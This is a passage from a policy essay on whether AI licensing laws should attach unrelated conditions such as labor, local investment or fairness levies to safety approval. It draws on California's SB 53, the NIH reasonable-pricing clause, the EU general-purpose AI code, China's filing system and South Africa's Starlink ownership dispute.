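Suppose a teachers' union and a safety group both back a licensing law that requires AI to be "safe", but the union is thinking of chatbots that harm children and the safety group of models that escape human control. Their disagreement would come out when an official reviewed the first application and had to decide how much weight to give each concern, and at least one ally might feel cheated. Critch avoids such alliances unless he is willing to acknowledge the different meanings openly. A list of separate provisions acknowledges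 them more clearly than one broad standard, because each ally can see which provision is its own.

The political argument therefore supports a package of separate rules in one law. An ally needs its goal in the law, and a union gains about as much from a wage rule with its own fines as from one attached to a model's license. An ally gains more from attaching its goal to the license if it doubts that the government will later enforce or fund a separate rule.

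### Bargaining before release

Once a company has released a model, officials lose much of their power over it. *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2023) argues for prior approval partly for this reason. Large companies treat small fines as a cost of doing business, and users come to depend on the product. When Italy's data protection authority acted against the companion chatbot Replika in 2023, many users were distressed. An official who acts before release doesn't have to choose between enforcing the rules and distressing users. Supporters of bundling can conclude that the government should ask for everything it wants before release, because a powerful company may never have to bargain again.

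That last step is doubtful, because a developer needs land and electricity as well as a license. In 2026 the governor of Texas paused new grid connections pending an audit. Construction unions can bargain even when no license is involved, and Jacobin argues that public hostility to data centers puts them in a good position to make demands about safety, job protection and profits. These are better moments to bargain for many goals, since a grid connection, for example, is directly about electricity. Supporters' best reason for using the license instead of a local permit is that a company can move a data center to another state more easily than it can give up a whole national market.

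Leverage is also limited. The developer in the earlier example would accept up to $500 million in costs to avoid an argument. If the safety fixes cost $350 million, officials can add about $150 million in other promises before the developer would be better off arguing. If reviewers then find another flaw that costs $100 million to repair, officials would have to drop some of the promises or accept an argument. They might have a little more room, since refusing to repair a known flaw would raise the developer's risk of rejection. When the safety fixes cost little, most of the $500 million goes unused, and supporters of attaching other goals can fairly ask why the public should let the developer keep it.

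The leverage argument, unlike the political one, supports attaching conditions to the approval itself. A legislative package can threaten a company with fines, but it doesn't let officials grant permission in exchange for commitments. However, leverage doesn't help officials choose which goals to attach. An administration hostile to unions could use the same license to require a developer to keep unions out.

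### Repaying the public

The fairness argument is that a developer that profits from a permission granted by the public should share the profit with the public, even if it could get away with paying less.

Governments have long charged for permissions in this indirect way. The legal scholar Richard Posner gave the classic account in *Taxation by Regulation* (1971), where he proposed that regulation serves partly as a form of taxation. This would explain why regulated companies so often used profits from some services to keep loss-making ones going. Scholars at the time often assumed that regulation either imitated competition or protected companies from it, and Posner pointed out that neither view explained this practice.

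Suppose a telephone company charges city customers $12 a month for a service that costs $10 to provide, and charges farmers $20 for one that costs $30. With five city customers for every farmer, the company breaks even. In effect, each city customer has paid a $2 tax and each farmer has received a $10 subsidy, but no money has passed through the treasury.

An AI license could work similarly. If officials require a developer to run an office in a poor region at a cost of $100 million a year, a developer with 50 million paying subscribers could recover the whole cost by charging each of them $2 more a year. The public would then be paying for the benefit it received. The comparison is loose, because a regulator that wants city customers to subsidize farmers usually has to keep out rivals who would undercut the city price. AI developers compete, so they would probably have to absorb some of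 the cost, and more of it if their rivals did not face the same condition.

Critics object that the charge is hidden. A legislature has to vote to raise a tax, but the cost of the office appears only in the price of a subscription. Many economists also think such charges do more damage than ordinary taxes, because a charge on one product distorts what people buy, and a broad tax can raise the same money at a lower rate.

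Brooks, Galle and Maher (2018) reply in *Cross-Subsidies* that the hidden charge is sometimes more efficient. Their main example is the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 U.S. health insurance law, which generally requires insurers to charge everyone in a plan the same rate. Healthy customers therefore pay more so that others can pay less. This works somewhat like a tax on good health, which people can manipulate less easily than taxable income. A charge may also do less harm if people accept it as the only way to get something they want, or if they barely notice it.

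These are good points about efficiency, but they don't help a voter who wants to know how much the government is taking and what for. Brooks and colleagues themselves mention that Jonathan Gruber, an architect of the act, joked that such charges work politically because of the "stupidity of the American voter". Officials could address the complaint about secrecy by publishing the terms and cost of every license condition, but that would also remove any efficiency that comes from people not noticing. A developer can also avoid a license condition, for instance by launching elsewhere, more easily than most people can change their health.

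It is also unclear whether the license creates the profit. A radio license can give its holder exclusive use of a frequency, so the public gives something up, whereas a safety license open to every developer that passes only permits what the developer could have done without the law. Malgieri and Pasquale, who cite radio licensing as a precedent, suggest a possible reply by proposing to treat data as a public resource. Developers who built their models from such a resource may well owe the public for it, but they would have owed it before applying for a license.

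Fairness is therefore mainly an argument for a tax or levy on AI companies. A package could include one, and it could apply to companies that don't need a license. Fairness supports a condition on approval only to the extent that the license itself makes its holder richer, for example because very few companies can get one.

### Counting more of AI's harms

Some supporters would deny that the extra goals are unrelated. They can argue that job losses and carbon emissions are also harms of AI, so a license meant to prevent AI's harms should cover them.

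Malgieri and Pasquale's proposal would attach some goals beyond safety to AI licensing. High-risk AI would be unlawful until its provider justified it. Their definition of high risk follows the draft EU AI Act and includes systems used in hiring, education, policing and border control. To get a license, a provider would have to show that its system met requirements for security, non-discrimination, accuracy, appropriateness and correctability. Governments could start with the largest companies' most troubling practices, perhaps once a system affects more than a million people.

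Under the proposal, a license would depend on the use as well as the software. One example involves a research finding that people who searched Bing extensively for information about Parkinson's disease moved their computer mouse with slight tremors, which only machine learning could detect. A health care provider could get a license to use this discovery for early diagnosis, but a company that intended to discriminate against the people it identified could not.

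Malgieri and Pasquale's five licensing requirements cover much more than weapons and loss of control, but they don't include job loss or emissions. All five concern the system itself and its effects on the people it is used on. "Appropriateness" is the loosest, and Malgieri and Pasquale hope that licensing will steer AI in more socially useful directions, so an official might interpret the word to cover jobs. Covering a developer's electricity supplier would require a much broader reading.

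Job losses and emissions are also hard to control one model at a time. If officials refuse a model that could replace translators, employers can use another developer's model. Developers apply for permission to release a model after training it, so a refusal saves only the electricity needed to run it. Supporters can answer that governments limit pollution from individual power plants even though no single plant noticeably warms the climate, and that refusing a model would discourage wasteful training in the future. This answer is fairly convincing for emissions, which officials can measure at each site, but it is much harder to estimate before release how many jobs a particular model will eliminate.

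Reviewers would also need new skills. Malgieri and Pasquale discuss a similar complaint about the EU's standards bodies, which critics consider unprepared to judge civil rights questions. They agree that the bodies would need investment, but reply that existing institutions may have to adapt until better ones are available. Reviewers would need even more expertise if a license covered labor markets and power grids.

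If the argument succeeds, it supports conditions on approval directly, because it makes them related to the license's purpose.

### Waiting for Congress

Many people who would prefer separate laws doubt that those laws will ever pass. Members of Congress have introduced several bills on federal AI oversight, but Congress has passed none. When Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, the California Governor's Office (2025) said the law filled a gap left by the federal government's failure to enact "comprehensive, sensible AI policy". If Congress passes one major AI law in a decade, a union that agrees to leave its goals out of that law may wait ten years for another.

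But an extra provision helps a bill pass only if it wins more votes than it loses. Suppose a licensing bill has 55 supporters in the Senate and needs 60 to end debate. A union-wage clause that brings in three senators and drives away six leaves it with 52. If Congress seldom passes AI laws, it will also seldom fix mistakes in them. Supporters of attaching other goals can reply that a law with many beneficiaries has more defenders when a later Congress tries to repeal it, but those beneficiaries would also defend its mistakes.

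The shortage of federal laws is a reason to put several goals into one bill, but not a reason to make each model's approval depend on all of them.

### California's SB 53 as a package

SB 53 put several goals to a single vote. It requires safety frameworks and incident reports, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and protects employees who report dangers. It also sets up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to give researchers and start-ups access to computing power. Labor organizations get three of the consortium's 14 seats, and its members must try to place the cluster within the University of California.

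Safety researchers might use CalCompute, but building it would not make a company's model less dangerous. A developer's duties are the same whether or not the state builds it. The CalCompute section takes effect only when the legislature funds it, and if a court struck down one part of the law, the rest could stand. SB 53 is therefore a legislative package, but it contains no license, so it cannot be used to compare a package with bundling in a licensing system.

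The law attracted a broad alliance. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) lists the University of California, the state labor federation and an ironworkers' council among the supporters, alongside safety groups such as Encode and the Secure AI Project. The California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade groups opposed it. The Assembly passed the bill 45 to 7. The Senate's earlier vote of 37 to 0 is weaker evidence of support, because the Assembly added the publishing and reporting duties afterwards.

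It is hard to tell how much of this support CalCompute won. The university stood to host the cluster, but the unions may have cared more about protection for whistleblowers. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener, which also included a plan for a public computing cluster. That bill would have barred the release of models with an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and created a board to oversee developers. SB 53 has neither provision, and its lighter safety duties probably did more than the computing plan to get it signed.

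A group that supports a safety bill to get another goal attached also takes a risk, because its part may come later or not at all. SB 53's safety duties have applied since January 2026, but the plan for the CalCompute cluster is not due until January 1, 2027, and the State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code* shows no filing yet. Even a finished plan would not fund the cluster. A group that backed SB 53 to get CalCompute gave its support in 2025 and is still waiting. If the law had made every model's release depend on a working cluster, the state would have had a strong reason to build one, but developers with safe models would also have to wait for it before releasing them.

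## Whether developers still seek approval

A developer that expects a long wait and a list of extra demands may decide not to apply. The earlier bargaining calculation covered a developer already in talks with officials, but a developer decides whether to apply before those talks begin. If it doesn't apply, officials can't ask it for a wind farm or test its model.

### When applying pays

A developer does at least as well by applying as by staying away if

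V − s − u − dT ≥ A

V is the value of releasing the model with approval, s is the cost of meeting the safety requirements, and u is the cost of the unrelated conditions. The review takes T months, and each month of delay costs d. A is the value of the outside option, written as W in the earlier formula.

The table compares a license with only safety requirements to one that adds an unrelated condition. The condition costs the developer $10 million and lengthens the review by two months.

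| In millions of dollars | Safety requirements only | With the unrelated condition |
|---|---|---|
| Value of release (V) | 100 | 100 |
| Safety compliance (s) | 20 | 20 |
| Unrelated condition (u) | 0 | 10 |
| Delay, at 5 a month (dT) | 20 (4 months) | 30 (6 months) |
| What applying is worth | 60 | 40 |
| Applicants among ten developers | 6 | 4 |

The last row covers ten developers that differ only in their outside options, which are worth $5 million, $15 million and so on up to $95 million. When applying is worth $60 million, the six developers with options of $55 million or less apply. When it is worth $40 million, the developers with options of $45 million and $55 million drop out, which frees them from the safety review as well as the unrelated condition.

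The condition's price alone would make only one of the two developers leave. If officials could add the condition without lengthening the review by two months, applying would be worth $50 million and the other developer would stay.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm the reviews prevent. If the condition is worth as much to the public as it costs a developer, the public gains $40 million in benefits from the four remaining applicants but loses two reviews. That is a bad trade if each lost review would have prevented more than $20 million of harm on average. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk starts at $1 billion in property damage, and a review that cut the chance of $1 billion in damage by two percentage points would be worth $20 million. If a developer that stays away shelves its model, however, the public loses the product, but no unreviewed model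 is released.

Supporters of bundling can fairly reply that an extra safety test costing $10 million and taking two months would drive away the same two developers, so the calculation is an argument against every expensive requirement. But unlike an unrelated requirement, the safety test would make the four remaining models safer. If developers will accept only a limited burden, a government that cares most about safety should put safety requirements first.

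They also reply that the ten evenly spaced developers are invented. If five developers had outside options worth $5 million and the other five had options worth $95 million, the same five would apply with or without the condition. A condition drives away only developers that were already close to leaving, and nobody has measured how many AI developers are in that position.

### Why enforcement matters

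For a developer that wants to sell in the country anyway, the outside option may be to release the model without a license. Suppose this would earn $90 million, because the developer skips the review and most of the safety work. If officials detect the release, they stop all the earnings and impose a $10 million fine. With a chance q of detection, the outside option in millions of dollars is worth

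A = 90(1 − q) − 10q = 90 − 100q

When the license has only safety requirements, applying is worth $60 million, and the developer applies if the chance of detection is at least 30%. With the unrelated condition, applying is worth $40 million, and the chance of detection has to be at least 50%. A government that adds conditions therefore needs better enforcement to keep the applicants it had.

If the chance of detection is 90%, the outside option is worth nothing. When evasion is nearly impossible and the developer has no alternative, the value of the outside option, A, is near zero and nobody leaves. In the example, officials could then raise the cost of the unrelated conditions to $50 million before applying stopped being worth it. The warning that bundling drives developers away therefore depends on weak enforcement or good lawful alternatives.

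Two critics of requiring approval before release have different worries, one about developers that cannot leave and the other about developers and users who can. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, warns that a government that can block an AI company's revenue can extract concessions, which might begin with protection against cyberattacks and end with demands about what a model says on federal policy. Castro, in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, expects foreign competitors to face fewer constraints and users to download models from abroad.

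Launching without approval is much easier to detect for some developers than for others. A large company that sells access to its model has offices, employees and paying customers in the country, so it cannot hide a launch. Someone who posts a model's weights online from abroad may be beyond officials' reach, and officials cannot recall the copies. Attaching unrelated goals to licensing may therefore raise a good deal of money from the developers that are easiest to supervise, while those that are hardest to supervise don't seek approval.

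### What developers can do instead

Developers have several lawful alternatives, and not all of them avoid a safety review.

| What the developer does | What it gives up | Does the model avoid the review? |
|---|---|---|
| Sells only in other countries | Customers in the country that requires the license | Yes, although residents may still find a way to use it |
| Stays under the law's threshold | Some size, capability or revenue | Yes, but a weaker model may also be less dangerous |
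| Releases later | Months of revenue and perhaps its lead | No, the review happens later |
| Sues over the condition | Legal fees and time | No, unless the court strikes down the license itself |

Being able to sell abroad usually gives a developer little reason not to apply at home, because it can do both. If applying at home would add $40 million to its foreign income, the developer should apply even if foreign sales are worth far more. Foreign markets become a real alternative when the developer has too few chips to serve everyone, or when a condition such as a share of worldwide revenue reduces what it earns elsewhere. They can also improve its bargaining position, because a company with other customers can hold out longer. Examples from telecoms are Starlink's dispute with South Africa over local ownership and Apple's with Indonesia over local content.

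The United States is currently a comparatively easy alternative to stricter countries for developers. After the September accord between Trump and six AI companies, Duball wrote in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the country would stick to self-regulation for major developers. If Congress made a license mandatory, any company that wants American customers would lose this alternative.

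A developer can also avoid a law by staying under its threshold. California's SB 53, for example, covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so a developer can stop just below that figure. It may also be able to divide its products so that some qualify for lighter treatment. The EU's AI Act requires less documentation from a developer that releases a model under a genuinely free and open license (Constantin 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*). In October 2026, Meta published the weights of a weaker model and kept its most capable one, Muse Wonder, closed. Constantin (2026) points out in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* that the exemption rewards this split. Meta also has a commercial reason to charge for its best model, so the exemption may not have caused the split.

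Suing over the unrelated condition, or waiting for a government that will drop it, costs the developer money by delaying release. In the example, removing the condition and its two extra months would raise the value of applying from $40 million to $60 million. At $5 million a month, a developer that sued or waited for more than four months would be worse off than if it had accepted the condition, even if the condition were certain to be removed. A lawsuit could still be worthwhile if one victory helped with many later models, or if the court suspended the condition while it heard the case. A developer that waits can also use the model inside the company, since a licensing requirement for public release would not prevent that.

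### The NIH's reasonable pricing clause

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the U.S. government's medical research agency, once attached an unrelated condition to agreements that companies could easily refuse. Under these cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs), NIH scientists work with drug companies, which can receive rights to the resulting inventions. From 1989, the model contract contained a "reasonable pricing" clause, which required the price of a resulting drug to bear a reasonable relationship to the public's investment and to public health and safety needs. The company might have to supply evidence that the price met this requirement. CancerNetwork traces the policy partly to the price of the AIDS drug AZT, which many people considered too high.

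The clause did not make the research sounder or the drug safer. NIH scientists argued at the time that drug prices fell well outside their mission of basic research, according to BioWorld, a trade news service. AI safety testers could make a similar objection if a government asked them to check wages.

An outside panel reviewed the clause in 1994, along with the scope of the agreements and companies' access to them (letter accompanying NIH 1994). NIH director Harold Varmus removed the clause in April 1995, saying in the NIH notice that it had "driven industry away from potentially beneficial scientific collaborations" without an offsetting benefit to the public.

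The number of agreements then rose sharply, and opponents of price conditions have cited the rise ever since. But in 1996 the NIH also began signing materials CRADAs, a new type of agreement that resembles an ordinary contract for transferring research materials. *The number of standard and material CRADAs executed by the NIH* (Love, 2021) gives separate counts of the two types for each fiscal year.

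| Fiscal year | Standard agreements | Materials agreements | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 20 | – | 20 |
| 1989 | 42 | – | 42 |
| 1990 | 32 | – | 32 |
| 1991 | 26 | – | 26 |
| 1992 | 30 | – | 30 |
| 1993 | 41 | – | 41 |
| 1994 | 31 | – | 31 |
| 1995 | 32 | – | 32 |
| 1996 | 44 | 43 | 87 |
| 1997 | 32 | 121 | 153 |
| 1998 | 43 | 106 | 149 |
| 1999 | 48 | 78 | 126 |
| 2000 | 34 | 75 | 109 |

The group Conservatives for Property Rights told the government in 2021 that agreements "immediately shot up" to 87 in 1996 and 153 in 1997. Love objects that 121 of the 153 were of the new type. The other 32 were standard agreements, the same number as in 1995. Love works for Knowledge Ecology International, which campaigns for cheaper medicines, but the objection is correct. For the later years that can be compared, the agency's own *Technology Transfer Statistics* lists the types separately and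 matches Love's figures.

Love's choice of 1997 makes the clause look a little better than the longer averages do. Standard agreements averaged 32 a year from 1990 to 1995 and about 40 a year from 1996 to 2000, an increase of roughly a quarter. But the NIH's budget grew quickly in those years, and standard agreements per billion dollars of budget fell from about 3.3 to 2.8. The annual number of agreements also dropped to 22 in 2006 and 23 in 2007, long after the clause was gone, so other causes can produce changes of this size.

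Critics of the clause have a better argument from the years before it, because agreements roughly doubled every year from 1986 to 1989 and then stopped growing just as the clause came in. But Congress had only recently created this kind of agreement, and early growth from 4 to 42 could not have continued for long. BioWorld reports that Barbara McGarey, then deputy director of the NIH's technology transfer office, told the review that the numbers had not fallen, but that this did not prove the clause had no effect.

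Counting agreements could also miss the most important losses. A price limit matters most to a company that expects to sell an expensive drug, so the clause may have discouraged a few valuable projects while leaving many minor ones untouched. The clause was vague too, and a cautious company might have assumed officials would interpret "reasonable" harshly. An unclear condition can burden a developer more than a strict one, because the developer has to allow for the worst interpretation.

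The clause probably discouraged some companies, but the nearly fivefold jump in agreements from 1995 to 1997 is not good evidence that it did. The comparison with AI licensing is limited, because a company that refused a CRADA could still do its own research and sell its drugs. The CRADA comparison fits voluntary testing much better. If CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, required AI developers to promise union labor in return for a test, they could decline, and the government would lose its early look at their models.

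### The EU's separable chapters

Companies can accept the safety rules in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI without accepting its copyright rules. Thirteen independent experts drew up the code, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). The code came out in July 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act, and signing is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance another way.

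The code has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The first two are for every provider of a general-purpose model. The safety and security chapter is for the few companies whose models are advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, although the European Commission's *General FAQ* says others may sign it too.

Euronews (2025) reported on August 1 that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the code. Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the Grok models, signed only the safety and security chapter. According to TechInformed, xAI criticized the rest of the code for "overreach", and no Chinese developer was on the list of signatories. Meta refused to sign any of the code, saying that it restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI".

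The Commission now lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI is still committed only to the safety and security chapter, and Meta still has not signed.

xAI's choice is the closest thing AI has to a test of bundling. Suppose a company gains $6 million from signing a safety chapter, because it has to do most of the work anyway and the signature saves it legal trouble. If signing the other chapters would cost it $9 million, it will sign the safety chapter alone. Offered only the whole code, it would lose $3 million by signing and would sign nothing. Nobody knows whether xAI would have refused the whole code, but its complaint about the other chapters makes that fairly likely.

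Meta could have signed only the safety and security chapter, as xAI did, but it declined. Separating the chapters helps when a developer objects to particular demands, but it does little when a developer dislikes the whole system.

Refusing to sign did not exempt either company from the Act, because companies that do not sign still have to show that they comply. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate their models and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). xAI, by then called SpaceXAI, had never signed the code's transparency chapter. It was still due to start adding invisible watermarks to Grok's text in every region in November because of the Act, according to 凤凰网's *xAI为Grok生成的文本添加隐形水印，响应欧盟AI法案* (2026). Customers' administrators can switch the watermark off for individual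 models.

How much a company gives up by not signing depends on how closely the Commission checks. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers began. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that the office still relies partly on companies' own criteria for what counts as safe and when to stop testing. An open letter summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) similarly complains that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations.

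Signing does not spare a company from scrutiny either. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic, both full signatories, for more information on how many safety incidents there had recently been and how the companies had changed their safety practices.

The code is not a license, and a company can launch a model in the EU without signing it. The AI Act itself also requires a copyright policy, so the copyright chapter is not an extra demand that officials added. The comparison supports the narrower conclusion that a government can keep a developer's commitment on safety even when the developer rejects everything else, as long as the developer can accept the parts separately.

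### Registration in China

China combines security review with rules about political content, and developers still apply in large numbers. According to Digital Policy Alert, rules from 2023 require a company to file a generative AI service with the authorities if the service could influence public opinion or mobilize people. Loesel writes that officials first designed the process as a light requirement that applied after launch. They then began to withhold approval until they were satisfied with a model's safety and its agreement with "core socialist values", which turned registration into licensing. Loesel opposes government approval for AI and uses China as a warning, but the description fits a system in which a company must complete its filing before it can lawfully launch.

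Chinese officials regard harmful influence on public opinion as one of the hazards, so they would consider the political rules related to safety, while a reviewer worried only about cyberattacks or biological weapons would not. For a developer deciding whether to apply, this disagreement matters less than the cost of training a model to follow the rules and proving that it does.

The number of completed filings has grown quickly. Cui (2025) gives figures for the first two years, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) covers 2025, and the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) has the latest figures.

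| End of | Services filed nationally | Applications registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | – |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Companies completed about 37 national filings a month in 2025 and about 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. In September and October they completed 133.

GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reports that Beijing officials cut the city's average filing time from four months to two by giving companies individual guidance. By then, developers in the city had filed 216 large models. In the earlier example, saving two months is worth $10 million, which equals the cost of the unrelated condition. A government that insists on extra conditions can therefore keep some applicants by working faster. However, the officials were describing their own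 success, and individual guidance also lets them easily make informal demands.

Developers have strong reasons to apply for approval. More than 700 million people in China use generative AI, according to ABC Color's *China ya registra 1.245 servicios de inteligencia artificial generativa* (2026), so approval is very valuable. A Chinese company can file at home and still sell abroad, so foreign markets give it little reason to skip the filing.

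Enforcement makes evasion less attractive. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm 植德律师事务所, reports that by July 2026 regulators had acted against more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules. That is over six times the number of filed services and registered applications combined. The figure covers many kinds of violation, so it does not show how many companies skipped registration, but it suggests that many developers risk breaking the rules even under a government that polices the internet closely.

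The regulator announces only completed filings, so the counts also leave out failed applications and products that developers abandoned because of the political rules. Some leading American developers are missing from the counts because they do not offer their models in China, though political content rules are only one possible reason for that. Apple, which has many customers elsewhere, did complete a filing to bring its AI features to tablets and laptops, according to 第一财经's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

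Small companies have an easier route. If an application only calls a model that another company has already filed, its developer registers with the local authorities instead of going through the national filing. The application must display the model's name and number. In the first ten months of 2026, developers registered 520 applications this way, slightly more than the 497 national filings.

A company with its own model has more to do. *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), written by lawyers who advise on Chinese technology rules, describes a "dual filing" requirement, under which the provider of a generative service files its algorithm with the central regulator and the service itself with the provincial one. Fixed paperwork like this usually costs a small firm more in proportion to its revenue.

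The system has not stopped people from starting companies. Founders set up 55,000 generative AI companies in China in the first half of 2026, 28% more than a year earlier, according to MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026*. Most of them probably do not train their own models. The local route lets them into the market but makes them dependent on a larger company's model, prices and political restrictions. The published counts do not separate small developers from large ones, so they cannot show how many small firms would have built their own models under lighter rules.

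China's experience is a poor guide for countries with smaller markets. If release were worth $50 million instead of the $100 million in the earlier example, the developer would still gain $10 million by applying for a license with only safety requirements. With the unrelated condition and the longer review, it would lose $10 million by applying, so it would not apply even if it had no outside option.

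## Local ownership and local content in telecoms

South Africa and Indonesia are smaller markets than China, and each has kept a well-known American product off sale over a condition unrelated to safety. South Africa requires local ownership of telecoms companies, and SpaceX has not launched its satellite internet service, Starlink, there. Indonesia demanded more local investment before Apple could sell the iPhone 16, and Apple agreed after four months.

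### South Africa's 30% rule

Apartheid laws shut Black South Africans out of much of the economy, including the ownership of large companies. The Electronic Communications Act of 2005 uses licensing to reduce the resulting inequality. Historically disadvantaged groups must hold at least 30% of a company's equity for it to get an individual license, which a national network needs. Regulations also require a minimum score on a government scale of contributions to Black economic empowerment.

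A shareholder's background has no effect on whether a network interferes with other radio signals. Sakeliga, a business group that campaigns for free markets, told the regulator in June 2026 that the rule has no rational connection to managing spectrum, protecting consumers or extending coverage. But the rule has a legal basis, because Parliament told the regulator to promote empowerment, much as Norway's legislature told officials to consider rural jobs when they review a genetically modified crop.

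SpaceX has refused to give up the 30%, according to TechCentral, a South African technology news site. Mzekandaba (2026), in *No Starlink licence application in SA yet*, reports that the regulator had received no application from Starlink for a license or a license transfer. Unnamed sources told MyBroadband that the regulator had effectively advised the company not to apply because it would reject the applications. If so, the lack of an application reflects the regulator's position as well as the company's choice.

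SpaceX did apply in neighboring Namibia. The regulator there rejected its applications in March 2026 for failing to meet local ownership requirements and dismissed its appeal in June, according to Legalbrief's *Regulator dismisses Starlink appeal* (2026).

### Equity equivalents

The proposed compromise is an equity equivalent, a program in which a multinational spends money on local development, such as skills training, instead of selling shares. South Africa's trade department approves these programs, and technology companies outside telecoms already use them. Daily Maverick (2026) reports that Microsoft won approval in 2024 to renew a program worth R1.32 billion, and that Dell has also renewed its commitments.

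The technology sector code sets the company a spending target of either 30% of the value of its South African operations in total or 4% of its South African revenue each year. A company with local operations worth R1 billion and annual local revenue of R500 million would spend R300 million in total or R20 million a year.

If the same company sold 30% of its shares at a fair price, it would receive R300 million. An actual sale would probably bring in less, because buyers with little capital often need a discount or a loan from the seller. Even so, a company that prefers the equity equivalent is paying to keep full control. It may also worry that other countries would ask for a stake once South Africa had one. If so, the cost of the condition in the decision rule for applicants includes whatever the company expects to concede elsewhere.

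Starlink has offered to spend R500 million (roughly $30 million) on free internet for 5,000 rural schools if it receives approval, according to Briefly's *Starlink Challenges South Africa's Licensing Framework Amid Ongoing Standoff*. The company says the plan could reach about 2.4 million pupils a year. R500 million would meet the 30% target for operations worth up to about R1.7 billion. Some of the money would presumably pay for Starlink's own equipment and service, so the offer could cost the company well under R500 million.

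### The minister's direction and the regulator's answer

Solly Malatsi, the communications minister, argued in October 2024 that the 30% rule was deterring foreign investment. He published a draft policy in May 2025, two days after a South African delegation discussed Starlink's license with President Trump at the White House. Critics accused him of tailoring the reform to one foreign company. Malatsi's department replied that any change would apply to every licensee.

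The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies published the final version, *Policy Direction to the Independent Communications Authority of South Africa* (2025), on December 12. The department told the regulator, ICASA, to "urgently consider" aligning its ownership regulations with the sector code, which recognizes equity equivalents. It counted about 15,000 substantive comments on the draft and said 90% were in favor, but this is weak evidence of public opinion because the commenters were self-selected.

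The legal dispute is over one sentence of the Act, which requires ownership of at least 30% "or such other conditions or higher percentage as may be prescribed" in regulations. Parliament added the quoted words in 2014. According to a memorandum accompanying the bill, the ownership requirement would stay "for the time being" and broader empowerment rules might later replace it. The department concludes that ICASA can accept equity equivalents by changing its own regulations. It also points out that ICASA removed the code's section on equity equivalents from those regulations in 2022. SpaceX's *Submission on Inquiry into New Individual Electronic Communications Network Service Licences* (2026) relies on the same words.

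In a short statement on May 13, 2026, ICASA disagreed. It accepted that it must apply the sector code when deciding who qualifies for a license, but said that recognizing equity equivalents "would require a legislative amendment". It did not explain why the words "other conditions" are not enough. The statute therefore does not clearly fix the 30%, but ICASA treats it as fixed, and applicants must follow that reading unless a court or Parliament changes it.

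Space in Africa's *ICASA Clarifies Licensing Rules for Satellite Constellation Operators in South Africa* summarizes a notice that ICASA published for satellite operators on June 29. A company that serves customers directly needs a service license, a network license and at least one spectrum license. ICASA cannot consider applications for new network licenses until the minister issues a further direction. In the meantime, a newcomer can negotiate to buy a license from an existing holder, but the ownership regulations also apply to that transfer.

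Malatsi promised in May to amend the Act. But the amendment bill, as introduced, does not cover ownership or equity equivalents, according to van Rooyen (2026) in *SpaceX breaks cover at Icasa satellite spectrum hearings*. At the start of October, Schutters (2026) concluded in *Starlink still no closer to SA market access* that neither of two pending changes to telecoms rules would make it easier for Starlink to enter the market.

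ICASA has since begun to address the shortage of network licenses. In a document published on October 30, it took the preliminary view that newcomers should be able to apply to it directly. ICASA has been asking for the necessary ministerial direction since 2016, according to an association of internet providers cited in *A decade on, ICASA edges towards new network licences* (Mawson, 2026). Comments are open until January 6, and public hearings will follow. With direct applications, SpaceX would not need to find a seller, but it would still face the ownership rule.

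A court may decide the question first. In November, Sakeliga asked the high court to set aside ICASA's decision and allow ICASA to accept equity equivalents (McLeod, 2026, *Court bid could open the door to Starlink in South Africa*). Even a telecoms lawyer who supports the 30% rule thinks the case has put ICASA in a difficult position (McLeod, 2026, *Lawyer who backs 30% rule says Sakeliga has Icasa cornered*). On November 19, TechCentral reported that ICASA would oppose the application (*Icasa to fight Sakeliga's court bid over 30% ownership rule*, 2026).

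### Why supporters insist on ownership

In a statement from the Parliament of South Africa (2026), Khusela Diko, who chairs its communications committee, calls empowerment in the sector "a constitutional and developmental imperative" and objects to officials negotiating it away for multinationals that don't want to comply. Her argument is strong because shareholders receive dividends and votes for as long as they hold their shares, while a training program can end without giving anyone a say in how the company is run. If the injustice was exclusion from ownership, spending on schools leaves much of it in place.

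Local companies that have already sold shares to comply have a fairness claim too. EUIdeas' *Elon Musk's interest in South Africa's digital market* (2025) warns that changing the rules to suit one company would create uncertainty among investors who planned around them. An exemption would also be hard to confine to Starlink. McLeod's *Telkom wants Icasa's BEE rules eased for everyone, Starlink included* (2026) reports that Telkom, an established operator, wants the empowerment rules eased for everyone and newcomers held to the same terms. A fair estimate of the losses from admitting Starlink would therefore include any local ownership that other companies later gave up.

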